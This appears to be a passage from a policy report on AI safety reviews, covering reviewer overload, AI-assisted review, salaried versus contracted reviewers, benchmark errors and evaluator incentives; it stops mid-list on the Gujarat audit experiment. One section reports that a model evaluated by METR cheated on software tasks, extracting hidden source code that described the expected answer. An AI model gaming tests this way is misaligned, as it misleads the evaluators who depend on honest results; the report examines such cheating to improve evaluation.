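The best evidence on what happens when reviewers are overloaded comes from the US Patent Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) covers about 1.16 million applications and 9,000 examiners. The office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion. For an application in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner (grade GS-7) gets 45.1 hours, while a senior examiner (GS-14) gets 23.4.

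The study compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences in leniency between examiners could not explain the result. Supervisors also assign most applications within a technical group at random, so it is unlikely that senior examiners received better inventions.

Examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications in grade GS-14 than in grade GS-7. The difference was 10.3 points after accounting separately for years of experience. Both differences are large relative to the 68% of applications granted across the whole sample. Examiners with less time also contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents, a sign that they had searched less. They were less likely to reject an invention as obvious, an objection that takes particularly long to prepare.

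An examiner who grants more patents is not necessarily making more mistakes, so Frakes and Wasserman checked US patents against the results of applications for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. The US patents that examiners granted after a promotion left them less time were less likely to have succeeded at the other two offices. This suggests that some of the additional patents were weak, though foreign offices can make mistakes too.

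Time pressure seems the most likely reason that grant rates rose after promotions. Promotion also raises an examiner's pay, but examiners received pay rises within the same grade too, and their grant rates eventually fell as they spent longer in that grade. Supervision becomes lighter only at the top two promotions, but grant rates also rose after the earlier ones. The main weakness of this explanation is the assumption that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

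The size of the effect can't be applied to AI reviews, which last weeks and have no fixed allowance of hours. Its direction depends on what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. Under US law, a patent examiner who cannot show why an application fails must grant it, so rushed searches lead to more patents. An AI reviewer who checks half of the evidence and reports "no serious problems found" creates the same bias toward approval.

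An organiser can reduce this bias by requiring reviewers to mark every claim they had no time to check as "not assessed". A rushed review will then contain more gaps instead of more approvals, and the developer will have to decide openly whether to release the model with those gaps.

#### Deadlines for new drugs

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to fund faster reviews, and in return the FDA has worked to target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

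A study of drug approvals found that they bunched just before the review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had roughly five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and were also more likely to receive a serious warning on their label. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the true difference in withdrawals could be much smaller or larger.

FDA officials disputed the researchers' data in a letter to the journal. The researchers corrected some of it and stood by their main conclusion. Even with perfect data, the comparison could not prove that haste caused the problems. Difficult applications probably take longer to review, so more of them may reach the deadline, and the drugs they cover may also be more likely to turn out unsafe.

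The patent study is better evidence because it follows the same examiners as their time changes, but the drug study measures harm that appears after approval, which is closer to what matters in AI. For AI reviewers, the release date can act as the deadline. A review that ends the day before a launch deserves more suspicion than one that ended when the reviewers finished their work, though it may have run late only because it was harder.

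### Can AI save reviewers' time?

A review involves a lot of reading, which AI can speed up. It can search thousands of records of a model's behaviour for signs of deception, compare a long risk report with the documents behind it, and write the code for routine tests. It does less to shorten interviews with staff or negotiations over what the reviewers may see, and it can't alert reviewers to documents the developer hasn't given them.

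Suppose AI halves the time a team needs for reading and testing in a six-week review, but the team has to check its work. The figures here are guesses:

| Task | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records and documents | 12 | 6 |
| Running tests | 8 | 4 |
| Interviews and questions to the developer | 5 | 5 |
| Judging the argument and writing | 5 | 5 |
| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 4 |
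| **Total** | **30** | **24** |

The review takes a fifth less time, and with four shared teams the mean wait falls from 3.1 weeks to about 0.9. Even a modest time saving is therefore valuable in a busy pool. But if checking took ten days instead of four, the team would save no time.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest trial of AI help for reviewers, run at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI system sent reviewers private comments on randomly chosen reviews, for example where a criticism was too vague to act on. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, which usually became longer.

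This suggests that AI can improve a review. But reading the comments and revising the text added to reviewers' work, so the experiment does not show that the same people could complete more reviews. Conference reviewers also judge finished papers, which are far easier to check than a developer's account of its own systems.

#### Why experts still have to check the results

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on checking. METR used software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

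The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Software can run the tasks and calculate all three figures quickly, but someone still has to decide whether a strange solution is cheating or just clever, and which figure to believe. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals from OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

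Reviewers could use another AI model to look for the cheating, but they would have to check a sample of its decisions themselves to learn how often it misses cases. The sample has to include attempts that the checker passed as honest, because any missed cases would be among them. A checker from the same developer as the model under review may also have learned to overlook the same things.

Confidentiality also limits the use of AI. A reviewer cannot paste Anthropic's unpublished documents into a model on OpenAI's servers unless Anthropic agrees. The alternatives are to use the developer's own model at its offices or an open model on the evaluator's computers. The first option uses the developer's product in its own review, and the open model may be less capable.

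### What shared test software can save

Shared software saves work that every evaluator would otherwise repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, offers Inspect, a free testing framework that evaluators can use to connect a model to a set of tasks and record its answers. New reviewers who have used the same framework elsewhere need less training, which also makes contractors more useful in a rush.

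Common procedures can save time before testing begins. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers follow emerging standards, to spend less time negotiating each evaluation, and appoint one person to deal with the evaluators. This takes little effort and reduces the time scarce experts spend waiting for replies.

Changing software or tasks takes work, however. In January, METR (2026) published time horizons based on new tasks and test infrastructure. To make the results comparable, it had to retest models, though it did not retest those from before 2023. When it combined its older estimates for those models with the new ones, it found the same long-run trend as before, with time horizons doubling about every 196 days. The agreement is reassuring, but METR needed staff time to establish it.

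Agreement among evaluators is also less convincing if they all use the same tests. The Frontier Model Forum wants shared frameworks because differences in method make results hard to compare, but it also notes that confidence grows when independent assessors reach similar conclusions by different methods. If three firms run the same tasks on the same software, a single bug can give all three the same wrong answer. Firms could reduce this risk and still save much of the effort by sharing the software that runs the tests and records the answers, while each writes some of its own tasks.

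## Do salaried or contracted reviewers produce better reviews?

Nobody seems to have given salaried and contracted reviewers the same AI review and compared the results. Later checks of three AI benchmarks found that expert reviewers had missed many errors, but the reviewers' contracts are only one of several possible reasons. Studies of grant panels and factory audits, which come closer to a comparison, suggest that expertise and training improve reviews, while familiarity can make them better or worse.

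### How to tell whether a review is good

An organiser can give reviewers a file that contains known errors and count how many they find. The organiser can have errors planted in the file or use an old evaluation whose mistakes came to light later. Counting false alarms is also important, because a reviewer who objects to every claim will catch every error.

OpenAI tested prospective reviewers before having them screen programming problems. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 problems, and prospective reviewers then had to pass tests based on those labels, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

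Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, as METR pointed out about the fault that researchers had planted in a model. Real past mistakes are more realistic, but somebody eventually noticed all of them, so a reviewer's score on them is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would find the kind that goes unnoticed.

#### Agreement between reviewers

Two people can also review the same file independently. If each examines the same 100 claims and rejects ten, but only three of the rejected claims are the same, they agree on 86 claims. That is only slightly more than the 82 or so they would agree on if each had rejected ten at random.

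Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If all their rejections were correct, the second reviewer caught three of the first reviewer's ten errors, or 30%. If the second reviewer also caught 30% of all the errors in the file, the ten they found imply a total of about 33. Together they found 17, so they missed about 16. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations.

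The estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers work independently. But both reviewers tend to spot the obvious errors, so the number of missed errors is probably higher than estimated. Reviewers trained at the same firm may also agree often because they miss the same kinds of errors.

#### A second look

A back-check, in which second reviewers recheck the first reviewers' work, can cover real work because it needs no planted errors. But the second reviewers can be wrong too, and they often have information that nobody had at the time of the first review. An organiser should therefore separate errors that the first reviewers could have caught from those that only later evidence revealed.

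### The case for each side

Salaried reviewers can build up knowledge of one developer over several years. In 2025, for example, Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure only after METR asked it to look again. A reviewer who remembers this will ask for the evidence behind that answer at the start of the next review. Salaried reviewers are also still available six months later to explain why they accepted a claim.

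The main argument for contracted reviewers is that they can bring expertise that an institution needs only occasionally. They may also notice problems that permanent staff have stopped seeing. Unlike a newcomer, someone who agreed last year that a monitoring system was adequate has an earlier verdict to defend.

An organiser can also replace a contractor more easily than an employee. If a contractor misses most of the planted errors in a test, the organiser can simply not hire them again. This is an advantage only if the organiser measures review quality. Otherwise, the organiser may drop reviewers who caused trouble instead of those who did poor work.

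Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes a related case for well-known experts, arguing that they are harder to pressure quietly because their reputations are at stake. The company, which evaluates how AI models handle politics and breaking news, also wants different kinds of expert on each panel. For a disputed military strike, a former policymaker might best understand the official signals, while an investigative journalist could tell first-hand reporting from repeated claims.

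Forum AI is promoting its own service and offers no data. Its point about mixing experts is sensible, but concern for reputation keeps reviewers careful only if outsiders can see their work. Much of the evidence in a frontier AI review is confidential, so a famous reviewer could do a careless job without the public finding out. A METR employee named on a published review also has a reputation to protect.

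### Three benchmarks whose errors got past reviewers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence of what a model can and cannot do, so an error in a benchmark can weaken a safety claim. Benchmarks are also useful for studying reviewers because researchers can count the errors that reviewers let through.

#### SWE-bench Verified

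Each SWE-bench problem describes a fault in real software, and the model has to fix it. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 of the problems.

Three developers separately judged whether each problem's description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions, rating each fault from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of them gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major issue. This removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI used 500 of the roughly 540 that were left to create SWE-bench Verified.

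The developers were not necessarily experts on the software, but they had time to get to know it. OpenAI doesn't say how it employed them or how long they had for each problem. The campaign was a one-off, so they may have been on temporary contracts.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

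| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One problem required a function named exactly "get_annotation", but its description did not mention that name. A model could fix the fault and still fail because it had chosen another name. OpenAI had asked the developers in 2024 to look for this kind of flaw. They may have missed it because the name looks natural to anyone who has seen the official solution.

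OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3, one of its models, did not reliably solve them in 64 attempts. Models are more likely to fail unfair problems, so the flaw rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. But even if all 362 were sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would be flawed.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, had earlier estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid, and noted that a looser standard could bring the figure closer to 5%. The two reviews of the benchmark reached quite different answers, probably in part because they used different definitions of a flaw. OpenAI also has some interest in finding fault with problems that its models fail, although the same audit also cast doubt on its models' successes.

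The engineers in 2026 had two advantages over the developers in 2024. One was that there were at least twice as many of them per problem, which matters a lot if each person is likely to miss a given flaw. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it, three reviewers will all miss it 22% of the time (0.6³), and six will all miss it 5% of the time (0.6⁶).

The engineers also knew that a strong model had repeatedly failed these problems. In 2024, the best GPT-4o set-up OpenAI tested solved 33.2% of the final benchmark, so a failure was weak evidence that a problem was unfair. By 2026, leading models solved about 80%, so their remaining failures were much stronger evidence of unfairness.

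Another reason OpenAI abandoned the benchmark was that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the official solutions or specific details of the problem descriptions, which meant the models had seen them in training. The 93 developers could not have discovered this by following their instructions, which covered the problems and not the models' training data. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that such contamination was likely.

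Salaried reviewers might have done better in 2024, but comparing that review with the 2026 one may not show this. OpenAI doesn't say whether the engineers in the 2026 review were employees, so both reviews may have used contractors.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions written by experts around the world (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers first tried each question on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Several reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback on each remaining question, and the organisers and expert reviewers decided whether to approve it. After publication, the organisers also invited the public to report mistakes.

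FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI research tools, later used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were misleading or conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules did not require them to fully verify the answer.

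The benchmark's organisers then checked a similar group of questions themselves and put the rate at 18%, or 25% when they counted disagreements between experts differently. Even the lowest figure is high for questions that had passed two rounds of review.

The selection process made the reviewers' job harder. It kept questions that models appeared to fail, including those where the model was right and the official answer was wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and models match the official answer on 70% of the sound questions but none of the flawed ones. The filter then removes 665 sound questions and keeps 285, along with all 50 flawed ones. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to 15% before review begins.

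These inputs are invented, but the effect would occur with any reviewers. An employee with a few minutes per question and no duty to check the answer would have missed many of the same errors. A better rule would have been to spend most of the reviewers' time on answers that several good models independently rejected.

#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of original mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 originally contained 300 problems, and Tier 4 added 50 harder ones.

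Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records errors that came to light in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a grading error, and another had a wording error. Epoch also corrected a public sample problem because its wording differed slightly from what the mathematicians had meant to ask. Several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

Epoch then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that this had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were valid. People still had to check them. On 12 June, Epoch released a corrected version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final count:

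| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| **All** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **42%** |

Specialists had vetted these problems, so a lack of mathematical knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors. An answer that takes hours to derive is slow to check, and a reviewer who follows the writer's solution can easily repeat its mistake. Epoch could repair 92% of the faulty problems, which also suggests that most of the errors were slips.

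The consequences of the errors depend on how people use the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections left the ranking of models much the same but raised their scores across the board. The errors would have mattered little to somebody who wanted to know which model was best at mathematics, but a developer that had promised extra safeguards once a model reached a certain score could have applied them too late.

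#### Why these cases can't settle the question

In all three cases, several things changed between the first review and the second:

| Benchmark | First review | Second look | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers per problem | At least six engineers per problem, plus a checking team | Stronger models had failed the problems repeatedly |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Graduate-level reviewers, then organisers and experts | FutureHouse's reviewers, with AI | The reviewers checked answers against published research |
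| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians | AI, then people | AI could help look for errors |

Showing that contracting caused these errors would also require a comparison with a similar benchmark that only salaried staff had reviewed and that was then rechecked just as thoroughly. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Reviews of safety claims also take weeks, rather than the minutes spent on benchmark screening, so reviewers have more time to notice a mistake. However, errors in a safety review may stay hidden for much longer. A mathematics problem has a right answer that somebody can eventually work out, but the question of whether a model's training could have taught it to hide its reasoning has no such answer.

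### Grant panels and factory audits

Research in other professions can separate some of the effects that the benchmark cases mix together.

#### Permanent and temporary members at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research and uses panels of scientists to score grant applications. Permanent members serve for several years, while temporary members join for particular meetings. Both usually have university jobs, so neither group closely resembles METR's salaried staff.

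Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) used this difference to test whether experts favour research in their own area or simply understand it better. Li counted a panel member as close to an applicant's area if the member had cited the applicant's earlier work. She then compared applicants whose panels had the same number of these members but different proportions of permanent and temporary ones.

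Permanent members have more influence over a panel's decisions than temporary ones. If both know equally well how good an application is, replacing a temporary member with a permanent one gives the panel no extra information, so any increase in the applicant's chances is a sign of bias. Li found that the applicant's chances did increase.

She measured expertise using the publications that later came out of the proposed research, including research the NIH had declined to fund. Panels were better at telling strong applications from weak ones when members worked in the same area as the applicant. This benefit slightly outweighed the harm from the bias.

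Li's study therefore supports allowing experts with some ties to a subject to review it, at least when other people also vote. It does not show that permanent members judge better than temporary ones, and her method depends on the two groups having similar knowledge. The ties she studied were intellectual, whereas a reviewer who owns shares in a developer has a much stronger reason to be lenient.

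#### Auditors who return to the same factory

Brands often pay outside firms to inspect their suppliers' factories for problems such as unsafe conditions or illegal working hours. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits. Audit teams reported more violations when they had more experience and training, and fewer when one of the auditors had inspected the same factory before. The number of violations reported also depended on who paid for the audit.

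Individual auditors who return to a factory may report less because they have come to trust the managers, or because they look again only where they found problems last time. Any improvements since the last visit do not easily explain the difference, because a new auditor would visit the same improved factory.

The study counts all reported violations, correct or not, so an inexperienced auditor who reports fewer could in theory be right. That seems unlikely in factories, where managers have good reason to hide violations and a thorough auditor usually finds more.

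These results give mixed support for using salaried staff in AI reviews. An institution that keeps its reviewers for years will have more experienced teams and more reason to train them, but it will also be tempted to send the same person back to the same developer. Return visits are worth more in AI reviews than in factory inspections, because a developer's monitoring system can take weeks to understand, while a factory inspection generally follows a checklist. Pairing one reviewer who knows the developer with one who doesn't would keep much of that benefit and reduce the risk of sending the same person back.

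### Which differences come from employment?

Most of the advantages that people attribute to one form of employment have another cause, which an organiser can change without changing anyone's contract:

| Advantage | What mainly produces it | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a developer's systems | Repeated reviews of that developer | Employees, and contractors who return |
| Memory of past mistakes | Access to old files and colleagues | Employees; contractors if the institution keeps good records and may share them |
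| Rare expertise | Years of work in a specialist field | Anyone, but few institutions can keep such a person busy |
| Fresh eyes | No part in earlier verdicts | New contractors, and employees who switch developers |
| Thoroughness | Hours, instructions and number of reviewers | Both |
| Availability for later questions | A continuing salary | Employees; contractors only if somebody pays for the extra days |
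| Easy replacement | A contract that ends | Contractors |

The differences in the last two rows follow most directly from the contract. Both could affect the quality of reviews without making any reviewer more perceptive. An employee who can return to check a fix may catch an error that the first review missed. An organiser who tests contractors and keeps only the best will have better reviewers after a few rounds, though so few people are qualified that there may be nobody to replace the others.

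Employment also affects reviews indirectly, by changing how much time an organiser is likely to allow. An organiser who pays reviewers by the day has a reason to limit their days tightly. A salaried reviewer may get an extra week if no other review is waiting, because it adds nothing to the wage bill. If contracted reviews are worse for this reason, a longer contract would solve the problem.

The benchmark cases suggest changes that would help both salaried and contracted reviewers. An organiser should tell reviewers to check that an answer is correct, not only that it looks plausible. Reviewers should try to solve a sample of problems before they see the official solutions. Old reviews are also worth revisiting when stronger models become available, because their unexpected failures can reveal errors in the test.

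### An experiment that would answer the question

To compare the two arrangements fairly, the organiser should recruit qualified people who would accept either one and assign them by lottery. Half would get a salaried post for a year, and the others would get a separate contract for each review. Simply comparing METR's employees with the contractors it hires wouldn't be a fair test, because people who choose a permanent job differ from those who prefer short ones.

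All reviewers would review the same four files, spread over the year. Each file would contain a developer's evaluation of an older model, with the evidence behind it, and five errors that a separate team had planted. They would all have the same instructions and five working days per file. The people scoring the reviews would not know which reviewers were on salary.

The experiment could also test familiarity. Before the first file, each reviewer would spend five days learning how one developer's systems work. Two of the files would come from that developer and two from another. If reviewers found more errors in the familiar files whatever their contract, the organiser would know that repeated assignments mattered more than salaries.

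#### How many reviewers it would need

Suppose one group finds a share *p* of the planted errors and the other finds a share *q*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must face about this many errors:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The result then needs a multiplier because some people are better reviewers than others. With 20 errors per person and a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

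| Shares of errors found | Errors per group | Reviewers per group | Reviewers in total | Reviewer-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 261 | 14 | 28 | 35 |
| 50% and 60% | 1,114 | 56 | 112 | 140 |

The smaller experiment would use about 9% of the 400 reviewer-months that the field might supply in a year, on the rough estimate above, which is a lot but feasible. The larger one would use 35%, which is too much to divert to a study while real reviews are waiting. An experiment with fully qualified reviewers could therefore detect only a large difference between salaried and contracted reviewers. Finding no difference would still be useful, because organisers could then choose mainly on cost and availability.

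A cheaper version could use benchmark problems. OpenAI found 93 developers who could screen software tasks, so recruiting 112 seems realistic. Epoch has the old and corrected versions of 135 mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, so reviewers could not look up the errors. Mixing the old versions with sound problems would make a good test of how carefully reviewers check. But someone good at finding errors in a proof may not be good at judging a safety argument.

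Both versions would miss anything that takes more than a year to build up, such as a detailed memory of a developer's past mistakes. They would also provide little evidence about specialists who would never leave a university for a salaried reviewing job.

Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. Such a fund could pay for the experiment. In the meantime, it could collect cheaper evidence by commissioning back-checks of ordinary reviews and recording, for each review, the reviewers' contracts, hours, instructions and number of previous reviews of the same developer.

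## How do payment and repeat business affect what evaluation firms report?

An evaluation firm that wants more work or access from a developer has a reason to be lenient if outsiders are unlikely to notice. In a field experiment in India, environmental auditors reported far more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. The same reform would solve less of the problem in AI, because even a firm that takes no money from developers needs their permission to examine unreleased models.

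### When leniency pays

A lenient review need not contain a false statement. A firm can call a serious gap minor, or avoid asking a question whose answer might embarrass the developer. The firm gains from this if

d × F > q × L

- F is the value of the future work and access that the firm hopes to get from the developer
- d is how much a lenient review raises the chance of getting them, compared with a candid one
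- L is what the firm loses if outsiders discover the leniency
- q is the chance that they do

Suppose a firm expects $20 million in future profit, including $4 million from one developer. A lenient review makes that developer 20 percentage points more likely to stay. There is a 10% chance that the leniency is exposed, which would cost the firm half the profit it expects from its other clients, or $8 million. The expected gain from leniency is 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million, which equals the expected loss of 0.1 × $8 million = $0.8 million.

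The inequality describes only how strong the temptation is. Few reviewers make this calculation, and many would rather lose a client than mislead the public.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued on similar grounds that large audit firms are more independent than small ones. A firm with many clients has more to lose if it cheats for one of them and the others find out. Their business works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if somebody catches it. With total profit fixed at $20 million, the developer's share of it makes a large difference:

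| Developer's share of the firm's profit | Expected gain from leniency | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2 million | $0.95 million | No |
| 20% | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | Break-even |
| 50% | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| 100% | $4 million | $0 | Yes |

If exposure costs the firm a fraction *s* of its other profit, the break-even share is qs ÷ (d + qs). Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%.

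A firm that worked only for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would earn an average of 20% of its profit from each. It could lower that average only by finding clients outside frontier AI.

DeAngelo also explained why a firm already doing the work is vulnerable. Suppose a firm is paid $250,000 per review. The first review costs it $300,000 because its staff have to learn the developer's systems, and each later one costs $200,000. The firm loses $50,000 on the first review and makes $50,000 on each later one. If the developer drops the firm after the first review, the firm never recovers its loss. But the developer would then have to brief a new firm from scratch, which gives an experienced evaluator some bargaining power.

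#### Does a large firm stay honest?

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron, so it had a great deal of business to lose. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that it also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. This was probably because the people who handled Enron depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did. An organiser should therefore ask how much a developer matters to the office or team doing the review.

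Dependence doesn't always make auditors lenient, though. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite studies in which auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to their local office, possibly because a big client's failure would hurt the office most. An AI evaluator that approved a model shortly before a disaster would also suffer badly, so L is very large. But q may be small, since most of the evidence that could expose a lenient review is confidential.

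### Developers can choose lenient firms

Developers can get lenient reviews even if every firm is honest, because honest firms differ in their methods and standards. Suppose three firms each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a safety claim. A developer that privately commissioned all three would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one favourable review, and could publish only that one. No developer is known to have done this, but the terms that require the developer's approval for publication would allow it.

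Bond sellers shopped among rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat that mistake.

Evaluators already seem to feel some pressure. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The quote is second-hand and isn't tied to a specific firm or review. It is evidence that some evaluators worry about access, but it doesn't show that they have changed their findings.

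### Whom the firm sends, and for how long

A firm can also make money by staffing a review cheaply. Suppose it charges either a fixed $120,000 or $4,000 a day, and that a senior reviewer costs it $2,000 a day and a junior one $1,000:

| Payment | Staff | Days | Income | Staff cost | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Senior | 30 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Fixed fee | Senior | 20 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
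| Fixed fee | Junior | 30 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Day rate | Senior | 30 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Day rate | Senior | 36 | $144,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |

A firm paid a fixed fee earns more by using junior or cheap temporary reviewers, or by finishing early. A firm paid by the day earns more by taking longer, and it could also charge the senior rate for a junior reviewer unless the contract sets separate prices.

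These incentives depend on how busy the firm is. Under a fixed fee, a firm may send an idle employee, who costs it nothing extra, instead of paying a better-qualified contractor. Under a day rate, a firm has most reason to prolong a review when no other client is waiting, because a busy firm can earn just as much by moving its staff to the next job.

Extra days can improve a review, so a day rate may be the safer choice if quality matters most. But unnecessary days use up scarce reviewer time that another review needs. The organiser could name the reviewers in the contract, set a fixed price for the planned work, and keep a reserve of days that the firm can use only after explaining why it needs them.

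A nonprofit has no owners to pay, so it is less tempted to write favorable reports to win repeat business. It may still want to finish a review quickly so that its best people can return to research they find more interesting.

### What individual reviewers stand to gain

A contracted reviewer may soften a verdict to get the next job. If the reviewer hopes for another 30 days of work at $4,000 a day, a harsh verdict that makes this 20 percentage points less likely costs them an expected $24,000. This assumes whoever hires them dislikes harsh verdicts. An evaluation firm that values candour may hire them again because they were tough. The risk is greater if the developer can reject individual contractors.

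A permanent salary does not guarantee independence. A salaried reviewer doesn't lose next month's pay when a developer is unhappy, but may hope to work there one day. In an invented example, a job at the developer would be worth $1 million more than staying, mostly in shares. If a harsh review cuts the reviewer's chance of getting that job from 10% to 5%, it costs them an expected $50,000, about twice the contractor's loss.

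Friendship can also influence a reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

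METR's openness about these ties counts in its favour, and Gyges gives no example of the ties changing a finding. But embedding will create more ties, because the six people at Anthropic now share an office with the staff whose work they assess.

#### What happened to bank examiners

The bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators have a mixed record.

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its bank supervision. People he interviewed described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. These were recollections from one institution after a disaster, so they show that examiners stationed at a bank can become too close to it, but not how often this happens.

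The evidence on job moves is more reassuring. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used published CVs to trace moves between American banking regulators and private employers. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If regulators won those jobs mainly by being lenient, one would expect fewer to leave at such times. Banks may have wanted people who understood strict rules. The study covers banking regulators in general, not just resident examiners, and data on job moves don't show what an individual left out of a report.

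The benefits of close supervision may also outweigh some bias. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisors' time because they ranked differently by size within their Federal Reserve districts. The banks that received more time had safer loans and did not grow more slowly.

AI evaluators lack the legal powers that may explain much of this benefit. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners after a bad report. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. A month later, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications, but the right to publish is of little use without continued access.

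### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some factories got their auditors.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visited three times a year, for about a day each time, and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. The scheme already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off inaccurate auditors.

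These safeguards did not work well. Factories that reported a payment said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $510), while a thorough audit cost an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Audits of textile factories, which made up most of the sample, were at the high end of that range. At those prices, some auditors probably never took the required measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business because accurate work was not profitable.

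#### What the researchers changed

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them in a reformed scheme, and the others continued to choose and pay their auditors. The reform had several parts:

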